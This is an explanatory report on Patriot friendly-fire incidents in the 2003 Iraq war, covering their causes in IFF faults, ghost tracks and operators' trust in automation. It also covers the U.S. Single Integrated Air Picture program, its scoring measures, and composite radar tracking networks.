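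The Tornado could have identified itself electronically in two ways, and neither worked. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was running but received no reply from the jet. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but it thought the jet most likely did not reply because of a power supply failure. If that failure shut down the whole transponder, the codes would have made no difference.

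The jet's IFF had passed a check before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any interrogation during its mission. Anyone who noticed the lack of replies could have warned the crew by radio. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew had to know about the fault to use it, and the board found the written instructions on the subject misleading.

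The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach the battalion only through a radio relay to a nearby battery that had voice and data links. The board suspected that this was also why the crew had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes. It thought a better view of the wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working.

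That is a reasonable judgment, but it holds only if another unit was tracking the Tornado as a friend, its label reached the van in time, and the battery's computer matched that label to the track it had classified as a missile. The Defense Science Board doubted that such exchanges worked well even for fully equipped batteries. A fuller picture would have given the crew a reason to hesitate, but the rules would still have let them fire in self-defense without asking anyone.

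Better planning might have prevented the Tornado shootdown even without a data link. The jet kept to the published speeds and heights for its return, but the planners who set them had not accounted for the Patriots' positions and missile range. If they had, the jet might have taken another route.

The error in the Tornado shootdown was isolated. One computer mislabeled the aircraft, one crew accepted the label, and there is no public evidence that any other unit had the same label for it.

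### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On March 24, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a U.S. Air Force F-16. The pilot responded by firing an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, according to AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The missile struck the Patriot, and was the kind of weapon feared by the crew that had shot down the Tornado. The Defense Science Board recorded that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile system.

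Accounts of the damage differ. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a repost of a 2004 news story, reports that the missile damaged the radar and hurt nobody. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a political scientist's study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that the missile destroyed the battery.

The public accounts do not establish whether the battery had labeled the F-16 hostile. A radar lock alone does not show that it had, because Patriots also track friendly aircraft. There is also no sign that anyone gave the pilot a wrong label for the battery. On the known facts this was another lone error, though the Patriots' reputation may have contributed. Ding notes that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often, and one had killed two British airmen the day before. The incident also shows that a shared picture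 has to show pilots where friendly batteries are, as well as showing batteries where friendly aircraft are.

### Two batteries and a headquarters agree on a missile

Shortly after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk from the Karbala area. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of events on the ground. A Patriot battery identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion headquarters, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the jet and also took it for a missile. Its crew concluded it was heading for them and the troops they were protecting.

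The matching reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The headquarters then gave the order that led to the launch of two interceptors.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, adds detail from unnamed Army sources. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown. His account needs some care. For example, he writes in one passage that the Tornado appeared on Patriot radars as a cruise missile and in another that it appeared as a ballistic missile, while the British board found that it appeared as an anti-radiation missile.

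According to Riggs's sources, the second battery, Echo, had seen many false missile tracks since arriving in Kuwait, but none like this one. Its symbol indicated that several Patriot batteries were tracking the object. The display also showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position.

The launch and impact points probably added much less evidence than they seemed to. Once a computer has classified an object as a ballistic missile, it can project the path backward to a launch point and forward to an impact point, so both points depend on that classification. The sign that other batteries were tracking the object was more persuasive because it looked like confirmation from separate radars. Echo's crew had learned to be wary of false tracks, but the apparent agreement seems to have overcome their caution.

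The crews also shared an expectation from before the war, when intelligence officers had told the battalion that Iraq would probably fire missiles with chemical warheads at forces near Karbala.

### Was there a missile track without a missile?

According to Hawley's 2017 account of Patriot, however, the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been and switched on its seeker, which found the F/A-18 instead. In his view, the jet happened to be in the wrong place, and the Patriot crew did not know they had fired at an aircraft.

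| | Central Command's summary | Hawley's 2017 account | Riggs's Army sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the radars picked up | The F/A-18, which crews took for a missile | Interference that looked like a missile | The F/A-18, displayed as a missile |
| What headquarters ordered | The targeted battery to "launch status" | Launchers to "ready", with no intention of firing yet | Launchers to "operate", which started an automatic launch |
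| Part played by agreement | It raised confidence at all three places | Not mentioned | The symbol showed that several batteries were tracking the object |

The Washington Post paraphrased the summary as describing an order to launch two missiles, but the NBC story quotes it as saying that headquarters ordered the battery to launch status and that the missiles were then launched. The quoted wording is compatible with Hawley's claim that the order was not meant as a command to fire. However, the summary also states that the staff had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that they expected to shoot.

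Accounts differ on what the radars detected. Hawley's 2007 report described the F/A-18 as misclassified, which is closer to Central Command's version than to his later one. Ding proposes a mechanism that could reconcile the two versions. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, which soldiers called ghost tracks. The radars would then have been following a real jet while reporting a missile that did not exist. This is also a better explanation than coincidence for why the interceptor found an aircraft near the false track.

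If Ding's mechanism is right, the second radar may have helped create the object that both batteries reported, rather than just failing to provide an independent check. Agreement between two neighboring Patriots that the object was a missile might then have been a symptom of the fault.

The evidence fits common-cause agreement best, because the second battery detected the object with its own radar, and both batteries used the same kind of radar and software. Some copying probably also occurred, because the headquarters acted on a battery's report and Echo's display showed its crew that others were tracking the same object. How much each mechanism contributed will probably remain unknown because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, after a long history of breakdowns and a shortage of spares.

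The network's clearest effect was therefore to make Echo's crew more confident in the wrong label, because they learned over it that other people had reached the same conclusion. The network also carried the order to launch the missiles, though it may not have given Echo the label itself.

### The order that set off the launch

The launch also involved a safeguard that commanders had introduced because of the Tornado shootdown. Hawley explains that they wanted a "second look" before any shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode and work through an engagement, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

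On April 2, the tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become available would fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

Keeping the launchers on standby as a safeguard had turned the order to ready them into the decision to shoot. Under the previous arrangement, everyone in the van could at least understand what automatic mode would do. Now a person could give an order intending only to prepare the launchers, and the computer would fire. Requiring someone to separately approve a shot at a particular track would have removed the ambiguity.

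Such a step takes time, and Hawley himself considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and fast for people to control each stage. He objects that automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence the computer's logic. The Army had adapted that logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft.

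Riggs's sources describe one check that could have exposed the misidentification. Operators could press a tab to see more data on a track, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone on Echo's crew checked this data.

There was little chance to correct the mistake after launch. Navy officials told White's father that White radioed that he saw two missiles launch, and that he tried to evade them, but they destroyed his jet in less than 10 seconds. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command concluded that no disciplinary action was warranted, although it found that soldiers had violated procedures for obtaining launch status. Its summary did not explain which procedures.

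### Faults that testers had already found

Hawley's 2007 report grew out of a study requested in 2004 by Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defense. Vane was worried by what he called "absolute trust in automation". Two of the 11 engagements by U.S. Patriot units had been fratricides. Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

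In a series of operational tests, Patriot's computer had misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the test results did not reach operator training or crew procedures. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

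Hawley found that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in both the battery and battalion vans. An Army board criticized the training as "rote drills", and the prevailing culture encouraged crews to trust the system without question. This made the battalion a weaker check on the battery, because a battery that asked for a second opinion was likely to get it from someone who had the same training and trusted the same software.

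Hawley had a stake in this conclusion because he had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He later said that a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. That praise may reflect some hindsight, but the Army's board and the Defense Science Board also criticized how crews had learned to use the system.

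Ding instead counts three fratricides in 12 engagements, or 25%. His figure includes the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired, so two of 11 is the better measure of wrong shots, though the sample is small.

Ding traces the problem to how the Army bought the software. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, won a contract to modernize the system in 1985. The work followed a waterfall model, in which developers fix the requirements at the start and then design, build and test in sequence. Operators try the result near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. In Ding's view, this left crews to cope with whatever the software handled badly.

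The Tornado case supports part of his argument. Feedback existed, because testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the fault was not corrected. Similarly, in 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software let an Iraqi Scud missile through to a barracks in Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 U.S. soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

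Ding considers ghost tracks a partial exception, because such an interaction between radars would have been hard to discover during development. That may be true, but some in the Army already knew about them by April 2003. Riggs quotes an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had experienced false missile tracks before the invasion. Nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and according to the report, sharing this information could have reduced the problem.

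The battalion in Kuwait then discovered the fault itself. Riggs was in its operations center when a missile symbol appeared and a Raytheon employee burst in, shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer sent daily reports about the false tracks to higher command, but Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce them for practice. According to White's father, the only warning his son's squadron received was the news that a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado.

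In the months before the shootdown, the forces in the region failed to pass on the warning that false missile tracks were occurring, although they could send such a track from a battery to headquarters in seconds. A better data link would not have fixed this, because none of the link's standard messages is for reporting that a type of radar has started producing false tracks.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

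The Defense Science Board's task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, considered Patriot's defense against missiles a substantial success, with eight of the nine engagements confirmed successes and the ninth probably one. On the friendly fire, it cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but identified three shortfalls: unreliable Mode 4 IFF, poor exchange of tracks between Patriot, radar planes and Aegis ships, and Patriot's heavy dependence on automatic operation.

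Army reviewers had reached overlapping conclusions in 2003. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) described an Army briefing that rated electronic identification of aircraft as "low reliability". *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper on air defense in the war, listed training and the ability of systems to work together as possible contributors to the friendly fire.

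The IFF shortfall clearly applies to the Tornado. It may have mattered less to the F/A-18, because a ghost track has no transponder and could not have replied even with better encryption. A reply from the real jet nearby might still have alerted the Patriot crew that a friendly aircraft was near the supposed missile.

In both shootdowns, the Patriot computer classified the aircraft as a missile, and operators had little time, training or encouragement to question it. The board therefore wanted operators to have more control over major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

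The lack of a common picture may have mattered in the Navy jet incident as well as the Tornado's. Echo's crew could exchange reports with its battalion and knew that other batteries were tracking the same object, but the known agreement all came from within the Patriot system. A third Patriot on the same link might only have agreed with the other two. A radar plane or an Aegis ship used different equipment and software, and might have shown a Navy jet and no missile, so better links to them could have helped both crews.

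### How well the changes held

The quickest change after the F/A-18 shootdown was the Air Force's rule that it must approve every Patriot shot, even one in self-defense. Patriots did not fire again in that phase of the war, but Iraq also launched no more ballistic missiles. The rule was therefore never tested in the case where it was most likely to fail, when a missile would arrive before the crew could get approval.

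The British board and the commander who reviewed its work focused on the aircraft. The commander wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after takeoff, and the Tornado to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. In May 2004, the Ministry of Defence reported that it was carrying out the recommendations. These measures would address a silent transponder regardless of the type of missile battery below.

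The U.S. Army wrote new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, and tried placing a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post. The center was meant to work more like the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, with more people and information than the small crew in a Patriot van had. It might also have taken over from the existing vans the decision to fire. Its designers had to show that it could produce better decisions quickly enough, and the larger team would still depend on information from Patriot's computers.

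The test of these changes went badly. Hawley's team observed the preparations from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006 and found that crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, fratricides like those of 2003 were, in Hawley's words, "still all-too-frequent", as were lost connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched wrongly. New equipment alone had not solved the problem, but because the crews were badly prepared, the test cannot show whether the new software and command post would have worked with better-prepared ones.

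By 2017, Hawley saw improvements. The Army accepted that the system was sometimes wrong, had added more oversight to the chain of decisions, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

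Ding similarly concludes that the reforms gave operators better software and displays but left the purchasing process that had produced the faults largely unchanged. As a contrast, he cites Air Force software used to plan flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which developers repaired within 12 hours using feedback from its users. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a wrong flight schedule usually leaves time for a correction, and one successful operation cannot show that the same method would make missile software safe.

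A later case may have occurred in Ukraine, where a Ukrainian F-16 crashed during a Russian missile and drone attack on August 26, 2024, killing the pilot, Oleksii Mes. Oliynyk (2025), in *WSJ*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal column whose sources blamed a Patriot and suggested that the cause may have been that Link 16 was disabled on the Patriots given to Ukraine. Ukraine has not officially confirmed this. The Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire* (2024) relays a New York Times report in which two senior U.S. military officials considered Patriot fire an unlikely cause. Both versions rest on unnamed sources, so the case is weak evidence. If the column is right, Mes's death resembles the Tornado shootdown, in which a battery also lacked information that other units could have sent.

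### More sharing, less trust in agreement

The Tornado shootdown is a good argument for sharing more information. The Patriot crew that fired had no access to the wider air picture, and the Tornado's crew had nobody to tell them that their IFF was silent. A message to either crew might have saved the aircrew. The F/A-18 shootdown is a reason to distrust agreement between units, at least when they use the same sensors and software. Echo's crew was in contact with more units than the crew that shot down the Tornado, but made the same kind of mistake with greater confidence.

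Two further episodes, both from Riggs's unnamed sources, make it harder to say whether batteries should be connected or left to work alone. Soon after White's death, the label for the other F/A-18 changed from unknown to ballistic missile on the display of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo. Alpha had orders to launch, but because it was farther back it had more time, and its officers held fire while they examined the flight data. The jet returned safely to its carrier.

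The next day, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Like the crew that shot down the Tornado, the battery had lost contact with its headquarters and had authority to shoot. But Echo's commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Sources told Riggs that the tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

Neither isolation nor an order from the network, therefore, always led to a wrong shot. Alpha's officers had time to look at the measurements behind the label, and Echo's had just learned how misleading the label could be. A network could have helped them most by sending information their own radar and software could not supply, rather than another Patriot's classification. Such information could have included a radar plane's report of a Navy jet at that position, or a warning from Jordan that the missile on the screen might not exist.

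## Why has a single integrated air picture been so hard to build?

The U.S. armed forces were already trying to build a common air picture when Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in 2003. Their program, the Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP), began in 2000 and lost its joint engineering funding after fiscal 2009. Its engineers wanted every service's air defense systems to run the same software for tracking and identifying aircraft, but did not achieve this. The technical problems were hard because each depended on the others. The larger obstacle was probably that each service paid for its own systems and replaced them on its own schedule. The program did produce measures for judging an air picture, and by these measures a picture can be identical everywhere and still be wrong.

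### What the exercises found

Masinsin's thesis, *The Single Integrated Air Picture*, describes a 1999 evaluation of how well U.S. air defense units passed identities to the units that would fire. The scores are classified, so he assigned his own color ratings. He rated two problems red, meaning they significantly harmed the mission: displays often showed several tracks for one formation, and aircraft did not keep their identities. Some aircraft fell back to "unknown" after a radar lost them. More dangerously, friendly tracks became attached to hostile groups when computers swapped or mismatched them. In one example from the thesis, a radar plane displayed track 1057 as unknown while another unit displayed it as hostile.

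*DoD Interoperability and Advanced Engineering Environments*, Quinlan's briefing from the Defense Secretary's office, gives one of the few published measurements of how long tracks last. Over 14 minutes of track history, the average track lasted two minutes. Each time an aircraft's track number changed, operators could lose the identity they had attached to the old number.

The data links were part of the problem. Forces used more than fifteen data link formats, and some connections barely worked. USS Horne reached other units over Link 11 about 80% of the time on its best frequency and less than 15% on its worst.

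### From written standards to shared software

By May 2000, the services and other defense agencies had spent a year debating what a single air picture meant. The U.S. Naval Institute, which called it "an elusive concept", reported that Vice Admiral George Nanos would lead the joint engineering work. A task force started that October and, according to Nextgov's *Task force shaping view of air threats* (2000), had a year to recommend how the services should keep their data and systems compatible.

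The engineers called the recurring faults "deadly sins". *Implementing the JBMC2 Roadmap* (Dutchyshyn, 2005) listed nine, including clocks that disagreed, navigation errors, inaccurate track quality scores, failed gridlock and different automatic rules for assigning identities. The engineers first planned to correct these faults with a written specification. According to *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP)* (Fairbairn, Wilson and colleagues, 2006), they gave this up because ambiguous wording led programmers to build systems that behaved differently, and because a specification for every platform came to look too risky and expensive.

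An earlier change to the Link 16 standard was optional, and according to its text, a system without it would be no worse off. In a later operation, some systems had adopted the change and others had not. Operators of the systems without it could not see where a ballistic missile was predicted to land.

The engineers then turned to the Integrated Architecture Behavior Model, a specification that a computer could run. They would write one description, not tied to any particular computer, of how a system should manage tracks, align sensors and handle identities. Each service would translate the model into code for its own ships, aircraft and vans. Testers would run the model and the finished system through the same script and compare the results.

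Shared software removes one source of disagreement between units, but a defect in the shared model could reach every unit and make them agree on the same wrong picture. The model's quality therefore mattered more than the quality of any one service's software. In August 2004, six industry assessors began a month-long review and found that the engineers had not always reviewed their code and had spent too little time resolving defects. They also could not fully trace the model's requirements back to what military users had asked for. Dutchyshyn reported corrections for each finding, and the assessors still thought the approach had significant potential.

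Contractors had more encouraging results when they translated early versions of the model, which worked in every computing environment they tried. But they did not integrate the code into a weapon system, and the trial produced too little information to check cost estimates.

By March 2006, the program had chosen the first systems to receive the software. They included Aegis, the Navy's E-2 and the Air Force's AWACS radar planes, a Marine Corps command system and, in part, the Patriot radar. In its February 2006 budget, the U.S. Navy expected the software to reduce duplicate tracks and improve combat identification.

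### How to score an air picture

The engineers needed to measure the air picture to know whether a change had improved it. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines eight qualities of the picture. Scorers compare the tracks in each unit's computer with the true positions and identities of the aircraft. Three of the qualities (clarity, continuity and accuracy) have two formulas each.

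| Measure | Formula | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Aircraft with at least one track ÷ all aircraft | 100% |
| Clarity: tracks per aircraft | Tracks that match a real aircraft ÷ aircraft with a track | 1 |
| Clarity: spurious tracks | Tracks that match no aircraft ÷ all tracks | 0% |
| Continuity: number changes | (Track numbers used for an aircraft − 1) ÷ time tracked | 0 |
| Continuity: longest segment | Longest time under one number ÷ time in the area | 100% |
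| Position accuracy | Square root of the average squared distance between track and aircraft | 0 |
| Identity completeness | Tracked aircraft not left as "unknown" or "pending" ÷ tracked aircraft | 100% |
| Identity correctness | Tracked aircraft with only correct identities ÷ tracked aircraft | 100% |
| Identity clarity | Tracked aircraft with both a right and a wrong identity on one unit's system ÷ tracked aircraft | 0% |
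| Commonality | Tracks that all units hold with the same number, position and identity ÷ tracks that any unit holds | 100% |

Tracks left as unknown or pending do not lower an aircraft's identity correctness score if another track identifies it correctly. Scorers calculate velocity accuracy with a formula like the one for position. For a whole exercise, they average most measures over time and across units, giving more weight to times when more aircraft are flying.

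Quinlan's figure illustrates track continuity. If one aircraft had seven track numbers, one after another, over those 14 minutes with no gaps, its number would change six times, or once every two minutes and twenty seconds on average. If the tracks were of equal length, each would cover about 14% of the flight.

The task force did not measure timeliness separately because it reasoned that late data would show up as missing, duplicate or inaccurate tracks. The public version of the document replaces the services' required scores with letters, so it shows what they measured but not how good a picture they demanded.

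### Three units, ten aircraft, one wrong label

Suppose three units are tracking six friendly aircraft, two hostile ones and two airliners. Each unit has one accurate track on every aircraft, and all three use the same track numbers. One crew labels an airliner hostile, and the other two copy the label. The first column below gives the scores for this case. The second gives the scores after one crew has changed the label back to neutral on its own system, and the third gives them when all three crews have marked the airliner as unknown.

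| Measure | All three say "hostile" | One crew says "neutral" | All three say "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tracks per aircraft | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity completeness | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Identity correctness | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| Identity correctness ÷ identity completeness | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| Commonality | 100% | 90% | 100% |

If all three crews give the same aircraft the same wrong identity, commonality is still perfect, because it measures only whether the identities they assign match. Identity correctness is only 90 percent, because each unit has the right identity for nine of its ten aircraft.

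When one crew corrects its label, the picture becomes more accurate but commonality falls to 90%. A commander who managed the force by that score would have a reason to make the correct crew restore the wrong label. Identity clarity stays perfect throughout because it compares the tracks on a single unit's system and does not measure disagreement between crews.

Identity completeness is also flawed, because a crew that calls the airliner hostile scores higher than one that reports it as unknown. The services' combat identification requirement avoided this by dividing correctness by completeness, which gives the share of assigned identities that are right, so "unknown" scores better than a wrong guess. The best safeguard is to require both this ratio and completeness, since a crew judged on the ratio alone could reach 100% by identifying only the easiest aircraft.

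Averages can also hide a fatal error. If one of 300 aircraft is misidentified for three minutes of an hour, and there are no other errors, identity correctness is still 99.98%. The task force reduced this problem by scoring friendly, hostile and neutral aircraft separately. In the example with ten aircraft, identity correctness for airliners alone is only 50%.

A more serious limitation is that measuring identity correctness requires knowing whose aircraft are flying, which exercise planners know but a commander in combat does not. The task force suggested that analysts without this knowledge could still estimate most of the measures by comparing units with each other or by checking one unit's picture for consistency over time. But in the first case above, comparing the three units would not reveal any error.

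Commonality was also a loose test of position. By default, two altitudes counted as the same if they were within 20,000 feet of each other. A track could still count as common if one unit had the aircraft at 7,000 feet and another had it at 13,000, which is close to the gap between the Vincennes crew's recollections and the ship's tapes. The descent reported aboard that ship would not have lowered any of the scores, because scorers look at the data in the computer, not at what operators read or say.

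The task force expected a better air picture to reduce friendly fire incidents, and it planned simulations and exercises to work out how much each measure mattered. The link between picture quality and friendly fire is plausible for duplicate and swapped tracks. It is weaker for commonality, which increases when crews adopt the same label, even if it is wrong.

### Why the faults could not be fixed one at a time

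Dutchyshyn set out three conditions that must all be met for a single air picture: the data must be correct, every unit must be able to get them, and all units must process them the same way.

Correct data depend on clocks, navigation and sensor alignment, and better correlation software helps only a little if the positions it receives are wrong. The computers also need to share a matching rule, because otherwise better positions help only a little.

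For example, suppose an airliner and a friendly fighter are 1.5 miles apart, and two ships receive identical reports. The first ship's computer merges tracks within two miles of each other, so it displays one aircraft. The second ship's computer merges tracks only within one mile, so it displays two. Giving both ships the two-mile rule would end the disagreement, but then neither would display the second aircraft. Commonality would be perfect but completeness would drop, so the shared rule also has to merge tracks correctly.

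Bandwidth is the third difficulty. Units running the same software produce the same tracks only if they have the same inputs, so they need to exchange more than one finished report on each aircraft. If 20 units see the same aircraft and each sends every radar update, the network carries 20 times as many reports as it would if only one unit reported. Distant units also need relays, which have limited capacity. The Navy and the Army each built a network that combines raw measurements, but the SIAP program had to work with many systems that lacked the radios to share them. Fairbairn and colleagues listed the computing power and bandwidth of older systems among the program's main challenges.

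### Separate budgets and older systems

In *The Single Integrated Air Picture*, Masinsin blamed the services' buying organizations more than technology. They were reluctant to spend research money on a requirement that the Pentagon's joint requirements council had not approved. A joint test command could check whether systems followed the data link standards, but it had no power to stop a service from fielding one that did not. Most air and missile defense systems had never received the command's certification.

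He wrote before the task force began work. The joint council later validated the program's detailed requirements, in September 2007, but that did not give the joint office control over the services' schedules or most of their money. Dutchyshyn's 2005 plan covered 29 programs, from Patriot and Aegis to bombers and drones, with milestones spread over fiscal years 2004 to 2020. Common software would have had to keep working through 15 years of changes while old and new systems operated together.

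The benefits also came late, because two systems process tracks the same way only if both have the new software. If five of ten systems have it, only 10 of the 45 possible pairs match, or 22%. The first service to pay therefore gains little until the others follow, so each has a reason to wait. This is an inference from how the program worked, but it fits what happened to the funding.

### How the program ended

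A wider effort to combine the services' air, ground, sea and space pictures ended first. According to the U.S. Air Force, a budget decision terminated it in fiscal 2006, and the Pentagon wanted officials to reuse SIAP's engineering process in setting a new standard.

SIAP seemed to be moving ahead in May 2009, when the U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2009) included money for putting the common model into Aegis. But the U.S. Air Force budget of February 2010 described SIAP in the past tense and showed $45.2 million for joint engineering in fiscal 2009 and nothing afterward. According to the Air Force, the Army and Navy would reuse what they could of the software in a smaller product, the Joint Track Manager. Funding for the Air Force's own SIAP project fell from $12.9 million in fiscal 2010 to $1.8 million in fiscal 2011. For fiscal 2012, the Air Force reported that it had no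 requirement for the project.

According to the U.S. Air Force, the joint office kept overseeing the Joint Track Manager on guidance from the Secretary of Defense, with the Army's integrated air and missile defense program and the Navy's Aegis modernization in the lead. The Army and Navy, which have the most surface-based air defenses, therefore continued part of the effort, but the Air Force, which operates most of the fighters, stopped paying for it.

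These budget documents record what happened to the money but not the reason for the decision, and they contain no sign that the software failed a test. The most likely reasons are the cost of changing older systems and the weak incentive to go first.

The program's measures remained in use after it ended. *Track-to-truth metrics*, from the documentation for the open-source tracking library Stone Soup, still uses SIAP formulas for completeness, duplicate and spurious tracks, accuracy, and changes of track number.

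### What still fails

In *Joint Air and Missile Defense Mission Command*, Behrens (2018) wrote that air and missile defense still had no single joint command system eight years after the joint funding ran out. Behrens, an Army colonel whose battalion had tested the Army's new Integrated Battle Command System, found that operators and their leaders were still largely responsible for making systems work together. The Navy had its own measurement-sharing network, similar in design to the Army's system. Behrens wanted one platform for all the services, with AI to assist commanders.

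The Pentagon's current effort, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is meant to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. A 2023 report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) said the effort was needed because the Pentagon had historically put individual systems ahead of their ability to work together, an explanation similar to Masinsin's. GAO was still examining how far the Pentagon had defined the effort. Each military department builds its own part, and the Air Force's is the Advanced Battle Management System. This leaves the SIAP program's incentive problem in place, because each department can again put its own systems first.

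In 2025, the Army was still working to connect its own sensors and launchers. The IFF faults aboard USS Gettysburg in December 2024 show that integration can fail even within one service, which should be the easiest case. The Navy's ships and aircraft could exchange tracks, but they could not reliably match each track with the evidence of its identity.

The old problem with message standards between services also reappeared in the 2013 Mode 5 test, when differing editions of the Link 16 standard kept some command systems from passing on the new identities.

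Allies make integration harder because they have their own budgets and older systems. The first systems chosen for SIAP software were all American, so even a successful program would not at first have covered a partner's missile batteries or fighters. It is still unclear whether Kuwaiti forces lacked the identities of the three U.S. F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, or had them and fired anyway.

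## Do composite tracking networks reduce friendly fire?

The Navy and the Army each built a network that computes shared tracks from the data of many radars, but the joint program never achieved this across all the services. These composite tracks probably lower the risk of friendly fire because they remove several errors that can lead to it, including duplicate tracks, gaps and some swapped labels. The size of the reduction is unknown because the published trials don't include a rate of mistaken identifications. However, one bad identity rule or software fault in such a network can mislabel an aircraft on every unit's display at once.

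### How the Navy's network computes a track

On an ordinary data link, a ship sends its finished track of an aircraft. With the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), it sends the measurements themselves: the distance, bearing and elevation of each radar detection, and the Doppler shift if the radar records it. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that invented the system, describes how this works:

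1. A ship's radar detects an aircraft, and the ship's CEC processor sends the measurement to all the other units.
2. Each unit's processor converts the measurement into its own coordinates, using gridlock to correct for misaligned sensors.
3. It decides whether the measurement belongs to an existing track or a new one.
4. It updates the track, giving more weight to measurements from more accurate radars.
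5. All units automatically use the same number for the track.

Every processor does the whole calculation, with no ship acting as the central computer, so if they all receive the same measurements, they should all arrive at the same tracks. Getting the same measurements to every unit requires a much faster and more reliable radio network than Link 11 or Link 16. Each unit has an atomic clock, which the network keeps within microseconds of the others, and an antenna that aims a narrow beam at one partner at a time. *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (Bath, 2002) lists the chance that a message never arrives and the method for deciding which detections belong together among the main properties of such a network. If one ship misses messages, its picture can diverge from the others'.

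If one radar has a typical error of 100 meters and another has 200, the best weights for combining their measurements are 80% and 20%. The combined error is about 89 meters, only slightly better than the first radar alone. Sharing measurements helps more when the first radar loses the aircraft, because the second keeps updating a track that would otherwise go stale.

CEC also lets a ship fire at a target that its own radar has never detected. The first such shot came in June 1994, when the cruiser USS Anzio engaged a drone using radar data from another cruiser, USS Cape St. George. The laboratory called the process "essentially transparent" to operators. That makes CEC easy to use, but a crew can fire without noticing that none of its own sensors has detected the target. The display shows which sensors contribute to a track, so a crew can check if it has time.

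### Which errors disappear

If three ships track an airliner and a friendly fighter with radars that each rotate once every 12 seconds, and their sweeps are evenly spaced, the network receives a new measurement of each aircraft every four seconds. An aircraft flying at 480 knots then covers about half a mile between measurements instead of 1.6 miles, so the computer is less likely to swap the two tracks when they cross. If each radar misses an aircraft on one sweep in five, and the misses are independent, all three miss it in the same 12-second period less than 1% of the time. That chance is higher if the aircraft flies behind a mountain that blocks the view from all three ships, because the misses are then not independent.

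| Error | How composite tracking helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate tracks | Computers group all the measurements of an aircraft into one track with one number | A badly misaligned radar can still create a second track |
| Gaps in a track | Other radars keep the track and its label alive | Every radar may lose the aircraft, or the network may fail |
| Swapped labels | Frequent measurements from several positions separate crossing aircraft | Aircraft in close formation can still swap, and then they swap on every display |
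| Missed IFF replies | Another unit may receive the reply | A dead transponder answers nobody |
| Conflicting identity rules | All units can apply the same rules | All units apply the same wrong rule |
| Misread displays | No direct help | A person can still read the wrong line or the wrong track |

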